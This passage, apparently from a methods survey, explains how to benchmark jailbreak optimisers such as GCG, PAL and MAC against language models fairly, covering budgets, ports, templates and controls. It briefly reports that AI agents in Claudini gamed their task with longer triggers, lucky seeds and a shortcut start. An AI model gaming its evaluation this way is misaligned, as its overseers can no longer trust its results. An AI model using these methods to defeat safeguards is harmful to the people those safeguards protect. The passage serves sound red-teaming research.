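The search tries to make these numbers large. $G_1$ rises as the correct label becomes less probable. $G_2$ rises as the strongest wrong label gains on the correct one, and stops rising once the wrong label leads by $\kappa$. Each attack performed the same with either function, so the paper gives results only for $G_2$. Jailbreak losses differ from one another much more than these two functions do, so this finding may not extend to them.

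More recent tools for jailbreak research tend to treat each attack as a single unit. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, the benchmarks HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix the harmful behaviours, judges and threat models, and take each attack as a complete method. Such a benchmark can't identify which part of an attack is responsible for a higher success rate. The toolkit EasyJailbreak does build its 12 attacks from smaller operations, such as rewriting the prompt, but it scores them only on the text of the model's responses.

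The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox has separate modules for datasets, models, attacks and evaluation. Each attack is a single routine that takes a model, its tokeniser and a request, and returns a result. The routine contains both the loss and the optimiser, so a tester who wants to give GCG a different loss has to edit the attack itself.

The toolbox is more useful for standardising everything around the attack. It corrects faulty chat formats and includes a companion package, JudgeZoo. This package implements 13 published judges and warns the user when a setting departs from the original. The toolbox also stores the exact tokens the model received at every step. Some chat formats insert the current date, so the same attack can produce different prompts on different days, and the stored tokens make that visible.

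Even the step that generates responses can differ between programs. To save time, testers usually have a model answer several prompts of different lengths in one batch, which should give the same answers as running the prompts one at a time. With the most widely used software and Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of batched answers matched the single-prompt answers over 256 tokens, even though the model always chose the most probable token. AdversariaLLM's own routine raised this to 71%, but it did slightly worse than the standard routine on Phi-3-mini, one of the six models tested. Two laboratories could therefore run the same triggers on the same model and judge different responses.

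### Modules written from papers

A shared library helps only if it contains the attacks a tester wants to compare, and rewriting each attack by hand is slow. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates the rewriting with language-model agents. One agent reads the paper describing an attack and writes a specification, another writes code that fits a shared library, and a third checks the code against the specification line by line. The system then runs the new module under the paper's conditions, as far as it can match them, and compares its success rate with the one the paper reported. Each module took an average of 28 minutes to produce.

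Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average makes the match look closer than it was, because modules that scored too high cancelled out modules that scored too low. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. If a new attack beats one of these modules by five points, the lead could come entirely from the module's imperfect reproduction of the original attack.

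The procedure also pushes the average upwards. When a module scored more than 10 points below the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to repair it. Modules that scored too high were not checked this way. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. This raised the overall average across all 30 attacks by nearly two points, and without the repairs it would have been below zero.

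A module that scores too high is also an inaccurate copy. The largest excess was 20 points, for SATA-MLM, an attack that hides a key word of the request and has the model fill it in. Fang and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to stronger retries in their version, and partly to more consistent handling of the hidden word. The extra attempts change what is being measured, as the retries in Generation Exploitation do.

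A paper's text often leaves out details that affect the result. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared modules written from the paper alone with modules written from both the paper and the official code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the published average was 77.0%. For one attack, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. The sample was not random, since Fang and colleagues chose some of the attacks for their unusually large gains over the published rates. Even so, a tester who ports an attack without its official code risks a weak baseline.

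Jailbreak Foundry covers only attacks that do not need the target's gradients, so it excludes GCG and its descendants. It also treats each attack as a whole, so testers can use it to compare complete attacks but not to swap their losses.

### One name, several algorithms

Two implementations of GCG can search differently. One cause is the step from tokens to text. GCG searches over sequences of tokens, but someone attacking a hosted model can send only text, which the provider's tokeniser may split into a different sequence from the one the search found. Suppose a request ends with "paint" and the trigger begins with the token "ing". If the vocabulary has a single token for "painting", the tokeniser will use it, and the model will not receive the two tokens used in the search.

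Earlier programs check for this problem by converting only the trigger to text and back, so they cannot detect a merge between the trigger and the text on either side of it. AdversariaLLM converts the whole conversation instead. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, its filter rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for the filter in nanoGCG, a popular stand-alone version of GCG. The difference is small on average, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that passed the older filters could not be produced by typing text.

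*AdversariaLLM* reports success rates up to 28% higher than those of existing implementations after this and other tokenisation fixes, such as correcting misaligned spaces and faulty end-of-turn markers. The model weights, requests and attack algorithm were the same, and the gain appeared only on some models. Its cause is slightly uncertain, because it is also attributed to corrections to chat formats and batched generation in the paper's introduction. A gain of this size could still be mistaken for the effect of a better optimiser if only one attack in a comparison had the corrections.

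Attacks on image classifiers provide an even larger example. These attacks alter an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and a better attack needs a smaller change. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*, using code from six public libraries and from the original researchers. They kept the default settings in nearly all cases and allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image.

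Cinà and colleagues measure this with a score they call optimality. For each attack they plot the classifier's accuracy against the permitted size of the change and take the area $A$ under the curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. They also combine the best result from any attack on each image into an ideal attack, with area $A^{*}$. The score on one classifier is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

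where $\rho$ is the accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size of change at which the ideal attack brings the accuracy down to zero. An attack that equals the ideal on every image scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds with changes up to $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The final score is the average over several classifiers.

In one set of tests on small images, the original version of an attack named APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starting points, which is one in the original and five in ART. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller changes. This explanation doesn't require a programming error in ART, and five starts might have helped under a higher limit.

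A port (a re-implementation in another library) can also outperform the original. In one setting with larger images, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 97%, while the original scored 39.1%. The two versions had different default losses, which probably explains at least part of the gap. Anyone who treated this as a comparison of search programs alone would have mistaken an effect of the loss for an effect of the optimiser.

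*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces such gaps to a wider problem with public libraries, whose developers frequently rewrite attacks without validating the new version against the original code.

### The acceptance test

Before using a port as a baseline, a tester should compare it with a trusted implementation of the same attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this for GCG, using nanoGCG as the reference. Both programs attacked Gemma-3-12B on 15 harmful requests with three random seeds each, for 45 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair shared the starting trigger, the target string and all GCG settings.

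| | TROPT | nanoGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final loss | 0.597 ± 0.384 | 0.633 ± 0.335 |
| Mean runtime for 500 steps | about 60 minutes | about 149 minutes |

TROPT reached the lower loss in 25 of the 45 pairs, close to what chance would give. The difference between the mean losses is 0.036, about a tenth of the spread between runs.

This is good evidence that neither version of GCG is much weaker than the other, but it does not show that they are equally strong. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations and the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.15. Analysing the paired differences could give a narrower margin, but with a margin of 0.15, 45 pairs would be too few to reliably detect a difference of only 0.1 between rival optimisers.

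TROPT's version was also about 2.5 times faster, although both programs ran the same algorithm for the same number of steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this to engineering, and mention that nanoGCG repeatedly empties the GPU's memory cache. If they had given both programs an hour instead of 500 steps, TROPT would have had an advantage unrelated to the search method.

The check covers one of TROPT's 17 optimisers on one model, and it compares losses, not jailbreaks. It would also miss any fault that both programs share. For example, nanoGCG's filter doesn't catch merges at the edges of the trigger, so a port with the same weakness would pass.

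A more thorough acceptance test would go from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. Give both programs the same request, trigger and target string, and compare the loss before any search. The two values should agree except for rounding. If they don't, the likely causes are the chat format, the tokenisation and the loss code.
2. Run matched searches on several requests and compare the final losses. Decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Two programs can draw different random candidates from the same seed, so single pairs will differ even when the algorithms are identical.
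3. Convert each final trigger to text, tokenise the whole conversation again and recompute the loss. If the loss changes, the search relied on tokens that an attacker cannot send.
4. Generate responses with the same settings and compare the success rates according to the same judge.

A port of an attack other than GCG should be checked against the official code, if it exists. When the port can only be checked against a published success rate, as with the eight attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt from papers alone, a mismatch doesn't show which detail is wrong, and a match may come from errors that cancel out.

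### Fair settings and disputed ports

A port can pass the acceptance test and still put an attack at a disadvantage, because the test uses the attack's original settings and the comparison may use different ones. When comparing optimisers, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave AutoPrompt and ARCA, another gradient-based method, the same number of candidates per step as GCG. They also reduced the candidates per step for the optimiser QCG from 8,192 to 1,024 to save computation. Equal settings make the algorithms easier to compare, but settings that suit GCG may not suit a different algorithm. Ben-Tov and Sharif acknowledge that they did not tune each optimiser for each model, and leave this to later work.

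Testers can try the original settings and the equalised settings on a few requests left out of the final comparison. The choice of settings matters little if the attacks rank the same under both, but if the ranking changes, testers should report both results. They should also spend the same effort on tuning every attack, because a new method that its designers have tuned for weeks will usually beat a baseline with default settings.

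Separating an optimiser from the rest of its attack can also change how well it performs. The random search in TROPT comes from an attack that used a handwritten prompt template and a loss on the first token of the response. It had neither in the comparison of optimisers, because every optimiser had to use the token-forcing loss with a plain suffix. A low rank would be evidence about the search algorithm under those conditions, but it would not show that the published attack is weak.

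Some attacks do not fit this division. TROPT excludes attacks that train a language model to write prompts or that use a language-model agent, and a tester can compare them with GCG only as complete attacks.

An attack's designers may also dispute the port. According to Cinà and colleagues, DeepSec, an earlier platform that tested 16 attacks on image classifiers, drew heavy criticism for flaws in its implementations. Such disputes can be hard to settle because a paper's description of an attack sometimes differs from its official code. The tester should record which of the two the port follows.

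Objections are easier to resolve when outsiders can inspect the individual runs. Ben-Tov and Sharif published the triggers from their comparison together with the model's responses and the scores. They also accept new optimisers on a public leaderboard that keeps the other conditions fixed, so a designer who considers a port too weak can submit a better one. A tester with fewer resources can send the port and its settings to the optimiser's original designers before running the comparison, and publish any disagreement that remains.

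## Equalising budgets and starting conditions

A comparison between two correctly implemented attacks can still be unfair if one gets more computation or an easier starting point. Running every optimiser for the same number of steps, such as the 500 in the original GCG experiments, is the simplest way to set a budget, but it does not equalise computation because the work per step differs greatly between algorithms.

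In the benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif, GCG drew 512 candidates per step. MAC, a GCG variant that carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, drew 256, PAL drew 128 and RAL drew 32. HotFlip, an older method, chooses its swap from the gradient alone, without computing any candidate's loss. The number of gradients also differs, since ARCA averages gradients over 32 samples at each step and RAL uses none.

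A common unit makes these steps comparable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measure an attack's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Ben-Tov and Sharif adopted their counter, and so did *Claudini*, which gives the formulas. For a model with $P$ parameters, leaving out the embedding tables, and a prompt and target with $m$ tokens in total, they are

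$$\text{forward pass} = 2Pm, \qquad \text{backward pass} = 4Pm$$

A forward pass computes the model's output and therefore the loss. It takes $2Pm$ operations because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass followed by a backward pass, for a total of $6Pm$ operations.

Suppose optimisers A and B each compute one gradient per step, after which A scores 512 candidates and B scores 128. The last row of the table assumes an 8-billion-parameter model, 100 tokens, and a cap of $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs per run. Ben-Tov and Sharif used this cap, which is roughly the compute needed for one original GCG run on their models.

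| | Optimiser A | Optimiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per step | 512 | 128 |
| Cost of the gradient | $6Pm$ | $6Pm$ |
| Cost of scoring candidates | $1{,}024Pm$ | $256Pm$ |
| Total per step | $1{,}030Pm$ | $262Pm$ |
| Steps within the cap | 364 | 1,431 |

With 500 steps each, A would get almost four times as much computation as B. Under the cap, they score nearly the same number of candidates, about 186,000 and 183,000, but B can change its trigger four times as often. Comparing the algorithms at equal step counts would not show whether many small steps work better than fewer large ones.

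The tester should count the candidates that the program scored. Filters discard candidates that an attacker could not type, so the number scored can be lower than the nominal 512.

### Queries, time and FLOPs

For an attack on a hosted model, access to the model is the scarce resource. Providers limit how often a customer can call a model and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives all attacks the same number of target calls. One call is one response from the model under attack, even if several responses arrive in a batch. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, and a tester can count them exactly but can only guess how many FLOPs a closed model uses.

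Counting only target calls leaves out the work that an attack does elsewhere. He et al. tested attacks that use a second language model to write prompts, and counted the calls to that model separately. ReNeLLM needed an average of only 3.9 target calls per request, with a limit of 100, but it screens its own prompts before sending them and may call the second model many times before it contacts the target. PAIR averaged 47.8 target calls but used the second model much less. Adding the two counts together would hide this trade-off.

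The word "query" needs a definition too. *AdversariaLLM* counts each forward pass through the model as one query. By that count, 500 steps of GCG take over 250,000 queries, even though the model may not generate any responses during the search.

Wall-clock time matters to a developer who has one machine and wants test results by the morning. It is a poor basis for comparing algorithms, because the same search can take far longer in one program than in another, as it did in the two versions of GCG in the previous section. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for FLOPs instead, because the choice of GPU, low-level code and batching can change running time by orders of magnitude. FLOPs also put gradient steps, calls to a second model and calls to a judge on one scale.

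He et al. object that this scale combines resources an attacker can't exchange. For example, an attacker whose account has been closed can't use spare computing power to get more calls from the provider. The objection is sound for hosted models but matters little for a white-box attack on an open-weight model, where nobody limits the attacker's calls.

| Measure | Best suited to | Main weakness |
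|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Attackers who reach the model through a provider | Leaves out work done on other models |
| Wall-clock time | Testers with fixed hardware and a deadline | Depends on code and hardware |
| FLOPs | Attackers who have the model's weights | Unknown for closed models, approximate for open ones |

*AdversariaLLM* records queries, time and FLOPs for every attack, so the tester doesn't have to choose a budget unit before the run. The size of the budget also matters, because attack rankings can change as the budget grows.

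### A case where compute and time diverge

Hu, Yu and colleagues, in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, present an optimiser called ADC. It replaces the tokens of the trigger with continuous vectors, which ordinary gradient methods can adjust smoothly, and gradually forces each vector towards a single token. The introduction states that the method clearly outperforms GCG with two thirds of the computation and half the running time. The detailed results on 520 harmful requests are more complicated:

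| | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum compute, relative to GCG | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.6 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Minutes on Vicuna-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Minutes on Zephyr-7B | 13.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

The two-thirds claim applies only to ADC+, which runs ADC first and, if that fails, continues with 100 steps of GCG. Plain ADC saves 7% of the compute, but on Llama-2 it takes only slightly more than half the time.

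One reason for the gap is that the compute figures are for a run that uses all its steps, while the times depend on when the runs stopped. On Llama-2, 95.8% of ADC runs stopped early because they had found a jailbreak, compared with 53.3% of GCG runs. ADC's shorter time on Llama-2 is partly a result of its higher success rate, so citing both as separate advantages counts some of the same benefit twice.

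Even the 7% saving depends on how a backward pass is counted. Hu and colleagues count it as one forward pass, because an attack needs the gradient only for the input and not for the model's weights. ADC runs 16 searches in parallel for up to 5,000 steps, and each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass. That makes 240,000 passes, compared with 257,000 for GCG, which runs 500 steps with 512 candidates each. (The paper prints a total for GCG that is ten times higher, but its percentages follow from 257,000.) The counter in *Claudini* treats a backward pass as two forward passes. Under that rule, ADC takes the equivalent of 320,000 forward passes and GCG 257,500, so ADC would use 24% more compute than GCG instead of 7% less.

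The lower count is the better approximation if the software skips the gradients for the weights. More importantly, a comparison has to use the same counting rule for every optimiser. The choice of rule matters most when one method relies on gradients and another on scoring candidates.

*Claudini* also ran ADC and GCG with the same budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs to make five models produce random strings of tokens. Their average losses were almost identical, 4.47 for ADC and 4.43 for GCG, though ADC did better on three of the models. This doesn't support a general advantage for ADC, but it doesn't refute the results of Hu and colleagues either, because producing random strings is a different task from jailbreaking.

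### Search cost and sampling cost

An attack uses compute once to find a trigger and again to sample each response. *AdversariaLLM* counts the two separately because attacks divide their compute between them so differently. GCG uses nearly all of its compute on the search, while Best-of-N, which randomly alters characters in the request, uses nearly all of its compute on sampling.

Under the same assumptions as before, and with a response of 200 tokens, one response takes about $2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 300 = 4.8\times10^{12}$ FLOPs. An attack that spends the full $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs on search and then samples once therefore uses about as much compute as one that samples 62,500 times without searching. But if the search ran on another model, the target model's provider sees one request from the first attacker and tens of thousands from the second.

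With separate records of search and sampling, testers can also account for reused triggers. If one trigger works on 100 requests, the search budget per request falls to a hundredth, while the sampling budget per request stays the same. An attack that needs a new trigger for every request must repeat the search each time. A tester who has both figures can calculate the total budget for any number of requests, but can't recover the two figures from a single total for one request.

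Calls to a judge should also count towards an attack's budget. They count as search if the attack uses the verdicts to steer or stop the search, and as sampling if it uses them to pick the best of many responses.

### Optimisers that stop early

Some optimisers finish long before the budget runs out. BEAST and AdvDecoding build a trigger one token at a time and stop when it reaches the required length. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, some of these optimisers used less than a tenth of the permitted FLOPs. These results describe the algorithms as published, but an attacker with unused compute would probably run them again.

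*Claudini* runs independent BEAST searches until the budget is gone and keeps the best trigger. BEAST still ended with an average loss of 13.58 on the random strings, far above GCG's, so unused budget was not its main problem on that task. The original BEAST stops after one minute, so its result depends on the hardware. Boreiko and colleagues replaced that limit with one that allowed more FLOPs, but they kept the original stopping rules of other attacks, so the attacks used different amounts of computation. It is best to report both a single run, with the compute it actually used, and a version with restarts up to the cap.

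An attack can stop once it succeeds, but averaging calls over only the successful runs can make it look more efficient than it is. Suppose an attack succeeds on half the requests at the second call and fails on the rest after 100 calls. Its successful runs average 2 calls, but all its runs together average 51. He et al. average over all runs, counting each failure as using the full budget. A fair comparison also requires giving both attacks the same opportunities to check for success during the search.

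### Limits on the trigger

Attackers are constrained by detection as well as computation. GCG's triggers look like gibberish, so a simple filter can detect them, while other attacks produce readable text but succeed less often. To compare the two kinds on equal terms, Boreiko and colleagues require every prompt to pass a test of how closely it resembles ordinary text.

The test uses a bigram model, which estimates how likely each token is from the one before it by counting pairs in a large body of text. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

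$$\left(\prod_{j=2}^{8} \frac{1}{\Pr(w_j \mid w_{j-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th token in the window. Perplexity is high when the pairs are rare. The window moves along the prompt, and its perplexity has to stay below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of the ordinary text in their validation data passes. Because the test consists of looking up counts, it is cheap and works identically for every target model.

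Attackers who know about the test would take it into account, so Boreiko and colleagues built it into each search. Their version of GCG, for instance, considers only replacements that keep the prompt within the limit. This lowered GCG's success rate, averaged over ten models, from 28% to 24%. Applying the test only to the finished triggers of the unmodified attack would have cut the rate to practically zero and made GCG look useless, when it simply had not been adapted to the test.

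The choice of test also affects the compute budget. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, an adapted random search succeeded 62% of the time both with the bigram test and with a test that uses the target model's own perplexity. The median compute was $5.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs with the bigram test and $2.3\times10^{17}$ with the perplexity test. Under a cap of $10^{17}$ FLOPs, the perplexity test would seem to offer more protection mainly because it takes more compute to run. The bigram test is less suitable for other languages because it is based on mostly English text. It rejected one of 300 harmful requests in English but 29% of the German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones.

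### Matching the remaining conditions

Before the first run, the tester should fix the following for all attacks:

- the length of the trigger, its starting value and the tokens it may contain;
- the chat template and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation);
- the target string for each request;
- the list of requests and the random seeds.

Ben-Tov and Sharif started from random triggers and gave every optimiser the same requests and number of seeds. *Claudini* shows what happens when these conditions are not held fixed. After running out of real improvements, one of its AI agents lengthened the trigger, searched for lucky seeds and started each run from the best trigger of the last one. The training loss fell sharply, but the gains did not carry over to new requests.

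The starting value can matter more than the algorithm. Another agent in *Claudini* had to make a model produce random ten-token strings with a fifteen-token trigger. It noticed that the string would fit inside the trigger and started the search with the string already there. The loss on new strings was 0.04, compared with 2.10 for the same agent's best version without this shortcut. In a later test, where the trigger had to override a user's instructions, the shortcut version did worse than tuned versions of existing methods.

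Some optimisers cannot start from a shared trigger. BEAST starts without one, and ADC starts with 16 sets of random vectors. In such cases the tester can let each method draw its own random start, as long as all 16 of ADC's searches count towards the budget for one run.

The system prompt can change how a model fails. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2. With these instructions, Gemma-7B often produced the target opening and then immediately refused, which they did not see without the instructions. An attack tested without them would have faced an easier model. The numerical precision of the model's weights should also be the same for every attack. *AdversariaLLM* makes users choose it explicitly because it can affect robustness.

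Matching seeds can equalise the starting triggers, but later random draws can still favour one attack. *AdversariaLLM* also warns that results may vary slightly between machines even with fixed seeds. Comparisons therefore need several seeds per request to show how much of a difference is due to chance.

### Tuning is part of the budget

Tuning effort needs a budget too, because a heavily tuned method will usually beat a baseline at its default settings. *Claudini* recommends that researchers who propose a new attack either compare it with baselines tuned by AI agents or apply the same tuning to their own method. This recommendation is based partly on the paper's own tuning of 25 existing methods.

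Tuning can easily take more runs than the comparison. Trying 100 settings on five requests takes 500 runs, while Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark used 45 runs per optimiser on each model. A tester can set a tuning budget like a search budget, giving each method the same number of trials, the same requests and the same FLOPs per trial. Manual design decisions are harder to count, but the designers can at least report how many versions they tried.

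A fair final comparison excludes the requests used for tuning. Suppose 100 settings are equally good and each measured success rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the setting with the highest measured rate will appear about 7.5 points better than it is, on average, while a baseline measured only once will have no such upward bias.

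Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is not perfectly fair either, since a method with ten adjustable settings needs more trials than a method with two. Someone choosing an attack may reasonably see that as a drawback of the method with more settings. Reporting results both with default settings and after tuning shows readers how much each method depends on tuning. Help from a method's designers is another form of tuning. Boreiko and colleagues tried several adaptations of every attack and kept the best, but for the random search they also consulted its designers after their first attempts gave weaker results.

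### Runs without any search

A search can also get credit for success that comes from the text around the trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked for this on Gemma-3-12B with a fixed, meaningless trigger of twenty identical punctuation marks. They measured universality, the average harmfulness score an automatic judge gave the responses to 100 requests not used in the search.

The meaningless trigger scored 2% when added to plain requests and 72% when placed inside a jailbreak template that other researchers had written by hand. Optimising a trigger on a single request inside the template added at most about 6 points. When the search used ten requests at once, two of the template-based attacks scored lower than the template with the meaningless trigger.

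Without the control, the 78% score would be credited to the optimiser, but the template accounts for 70 of the 76 points gained over the plain requests. Search has more room to help when the trigger is used alone, because here the template had already achieved most of what a trigger could. The result does undermine comparisons in which only one attack has a template. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, for example, the adapted random search averaged 82% and GCG 24%, but only the random search had a handwritten template, so the gap doesn't measure how well the two algorithms search.

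He et al. provide further evidence that a template can be effective by itself. A single fixed template that presents the request as a programming task succeeded on 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with one call per request. PAIR, which rewrites its prompts after every response, still had a lower success rate after ten calls.

Every template and every warm start (a starting trigger that already contains useful text) needs its own control run without search. For a template, the tester inserts a meaningless trigger of the usual length. For a warm start, the tester evaluates the starting text before the first search step. Both controls need the same requests, sampling settings, number of attempts and judge as the full attack. The search's contribution is only the difference between the full attack's result and the control's.

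Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried a warm start containing a request to answer affirmatively. Its median universality was more than double that of the ordinary random start, but their controls do not include the warm-start text before optimisation, so the gain could come from a better search or from the text itself. If an earlier search produced the warm start, that search should also count towards the budget.

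## Comparing optimisers while the loss stays fixed

When two optimisers minimise the same loss on the same prompts with the same budget, the lowest loss each one reaches measures how well it searches, even if that loss predicts jailbreaks poorly. The comparison also needs no judge, which removes one source of error.

It is fairer to compare optimisers by the lowest loss reached during a run than by the final loss. At every step, GCG moves to the best candidate in its batch even if the current trigger has a lower loss, so a run can end on a worse trigger than one it found earlier.

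### How the main families search

GCG and related attacks use the gradient to decide which token swaps to try. HotFlip chooses swaps from the gradient alone, whereas GCG uses it only to make a shortlist and then checks the true loss. GASLITE averages the gradient over ten samples and makes seven swaps per step, checking 256 candidates for each.

MAC alters the gradient that GCG uses. It keeps a running average, so the shortlists depend on earlier steps as well as the current one:

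$$m_k = \mu\, m_{k-1} + (1-\mu)\, g_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $m_k$ is the average that replaces it. If $\mu = 0.6$, the current gradient has a weight of 0.4, the one before it 0.24 and the one before that 0.144. Since each gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a swap, averaging can smooth out some of the errors. Ben-Tov and Sharif set $\mu$ to 0.6, but *Claudini*, which gives the formula, lists 0.4 as MAC's default, so their versions of MAC may differ slightly.

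Against an open-weight model, PAL can use the target's own gradients instead of a second model's. It then draws fewer candidates per step than GCG and samples them differently, changes that Ben-Tov and Sharif describe as slight.

Continuous relaxation replaces tokens with quantities that can change smoothly. GBDA learns a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each position, samples 100 triggers from these distributions and keeps the best. PEZ adjusts a vector for each position and converts it to a real token at every step. Converting back to real tokens is the weak point of these methods, because a blend of several tokens can have a low loss even when no single token near it does.

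Random search needs no gradient. The version in Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark replaces a block of up to four neighbouring tokens with random ones, using smaller blocks as the run goes on. It tries 128 such changes per step and restarts with a new trigger after 50 steps without improvement. QCG changes one random token in each of 1,024 candidates and keeps a pool of the 128 best triggers found so far.

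BEAST and AdvDecoding use beam search to build the trigger one token at a time. At each step, BEAST takes 15 partial triggers, samples 15 candidate next tokens for each from the target model's predictions, and keeps the 15 extended triggers with the lowest loss. A full search scores about 4,500 partial triggers. AdvDecoding works similarly but samples tokens from a second, smaller model.

### A benchmark of 14 optimisers

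Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. Each optimiser attacked the same 15 harmful requests with three random seeds, for 45 runs per model and 180 runs per optimiser. Each run optimised a 20-token trigger to minimise the token-forcing loss for an affirmative target, with a cap of $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. For every combination of model, request and seed, they ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, and averaged the ranks.

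PAL had the best mean rank, at about 3, followed by MAC at about 3.5. GCG, the usual choice in safety benchmarks, was at about 4.5, and only PAL beat it by a statistically significant margin. The two older continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, ranked below most of the others, as did BEAST and AdvDecoding. HotFlip was last by a clear margin.

Averaging ranks instead of losses stops the hardest models from dominating the result. In *Claudini*, for example, GCG's average loss ranges from 1.78 on one model to 7.62 on another, so a small relative improvement on the second model would outweigh a large one on the first. But ranks discard the size of each win. An optimiser that wins nine runs by 0.01 and loses the tenth by 2.0 has a better mean rank than its rival but a worse mean loss.

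An optimiser's mean rank also depends on which other optimisers are included. Ben-Tov and Sharif later combined PAL's settings with MAC's running average into a new optimiser, McPAL, and added it to the ranking. McPAL came first with a mean rank of 3.26. PAL's mean rank worsened to 3.49 and MAC's to 4.03, although neither optimiser had changed, because McPAL beat each of them in roughly half the tasks. The three mean ranks are too close for the benchmark to distinguish the optimisers.

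### What explains the order at the top

PAL, MAC and GCG differ in the features their designers emphasise and in how many candidates they score before each change to the trigger. The step counts in this table are for an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, as assumed in the previous section.

| | PAL | MAC | GCG | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the shortlists | Gradient | Averaged gradient | Gradient | Random numbers |
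| Candidates per step | 128 | 256 | 512 | 32 |
| Steps within the cap | 1,431 | 723 | 364 | 5,859 |
| Mean rank | about 3 | about 3.5 | about 4.5 | about 5 |

All four optimisers evaluate between 183,000 and 188,000 candidates in a full run. Among the three that use gradients, those that change the trigger more often rank higher. Batch size alone could therefore explain the order, without MAC's running average or PAL's sampling. Running GCG with 128 and 256 candidates per step under the same cap would test this. If PAL beats the original GCG, that still shows the published algorithm is better at its published settings, but it doesn't show which of its changes to copy.

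### RAL and the value of the gradient

RAL replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers, so its shortlists contain arbitrary tokens and only the computed losses guide the search. Even so, its mean rank was too close to GCG's to distinguish the two methods on this benchmark, and no other gradient-free method did better.

GCG's main idea is to use the gradient to choose which swaps to try, so it is surprising that RAL did about as well without it, using the same compute. RAL needs the probabilities of the target tokens but not the model's weights, so more people could run such an attack. A provider that reveals those probabilities may therefore get little protection from hiding the weights.

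However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient. RAL scores a sixteenth as many candidates per step as GCG and takes about sixteen times as many steps, so frequent changes may make up for poor shortlists. RAL and PAL also differ in more than the gradient, since PAL scores four times as many candidates per step. A clean test would run PAL with real and with random gradients at the same batch size, and repeat this for several batch sizes. Until someone does that, RAL is most useful as a baseline that a new gradient-based optimiser should beat before anyone concludes that its gradients are worth computing.

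### Smaller budgets and a different task

Ben-Tov and Sharif recomputed the ranking at three smaller budgets. The middle column gives the rank correlation with the full-budget ranking, where 1 means an identical order. The last column is again calculated for an 8-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens.

| Budget in FLOPs | Correlation with the full-budget ranking | GCG steps within the budget |
|---|---|---|
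| $10^{17}$ | 0.98 | 121 |
| $3\times10^{16}$ | 0.91 | 36 |
| $10^{16}$ | 0.58 | 12 |

PAL was first and HotFlip last at every budget, and MAC stayed in the top three. The rankings of the other methods changed more. BEAST and AdvDecoding did better at small budgets because they reach a fairly low loss quickly and then stop improving. At the smallest budget, GCG has time to replace at most 12 of its 20 random tokens, so the ranking there mostly reflects how fast each method improves at first. A developer who wants a quick test after every training run may need a different optimiser from one who runs a single thorough evaluation.

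These rankings compare the optimisers at early points in the same runs. They don't show how each optimiser would perform if its designers had tuned it for a short run. Random search, for instance, shrinks its blocks on a schedule, so its blocks are still large at an early cut-off.

The second check used a different kind of model, an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search engine can use these numbers to find passages whose numbers are close to a query's. The attacker adds a 30-token trigger to a malicious passage so that the engine returns it for queries on a chosen subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran all 14 optimisers on four embedding models, with eight subjects and three seeds each, and measured the loss by how far the passage was from the average query.

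The optimisers' ranking on this test correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on jailbreaks. PAL, MAC and GCG led with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14, though the gaps between them were not significant. The models, loss and trigger length all differed between the two tests, so the agreement is good evidence that the broad order reflects the search algorithms. The agreement is less informative about the algorithms' details, because every optimiser kept its settings from the jailbreak test, and a batch size that helped PAL there could help it here too.

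### Forcing random strings

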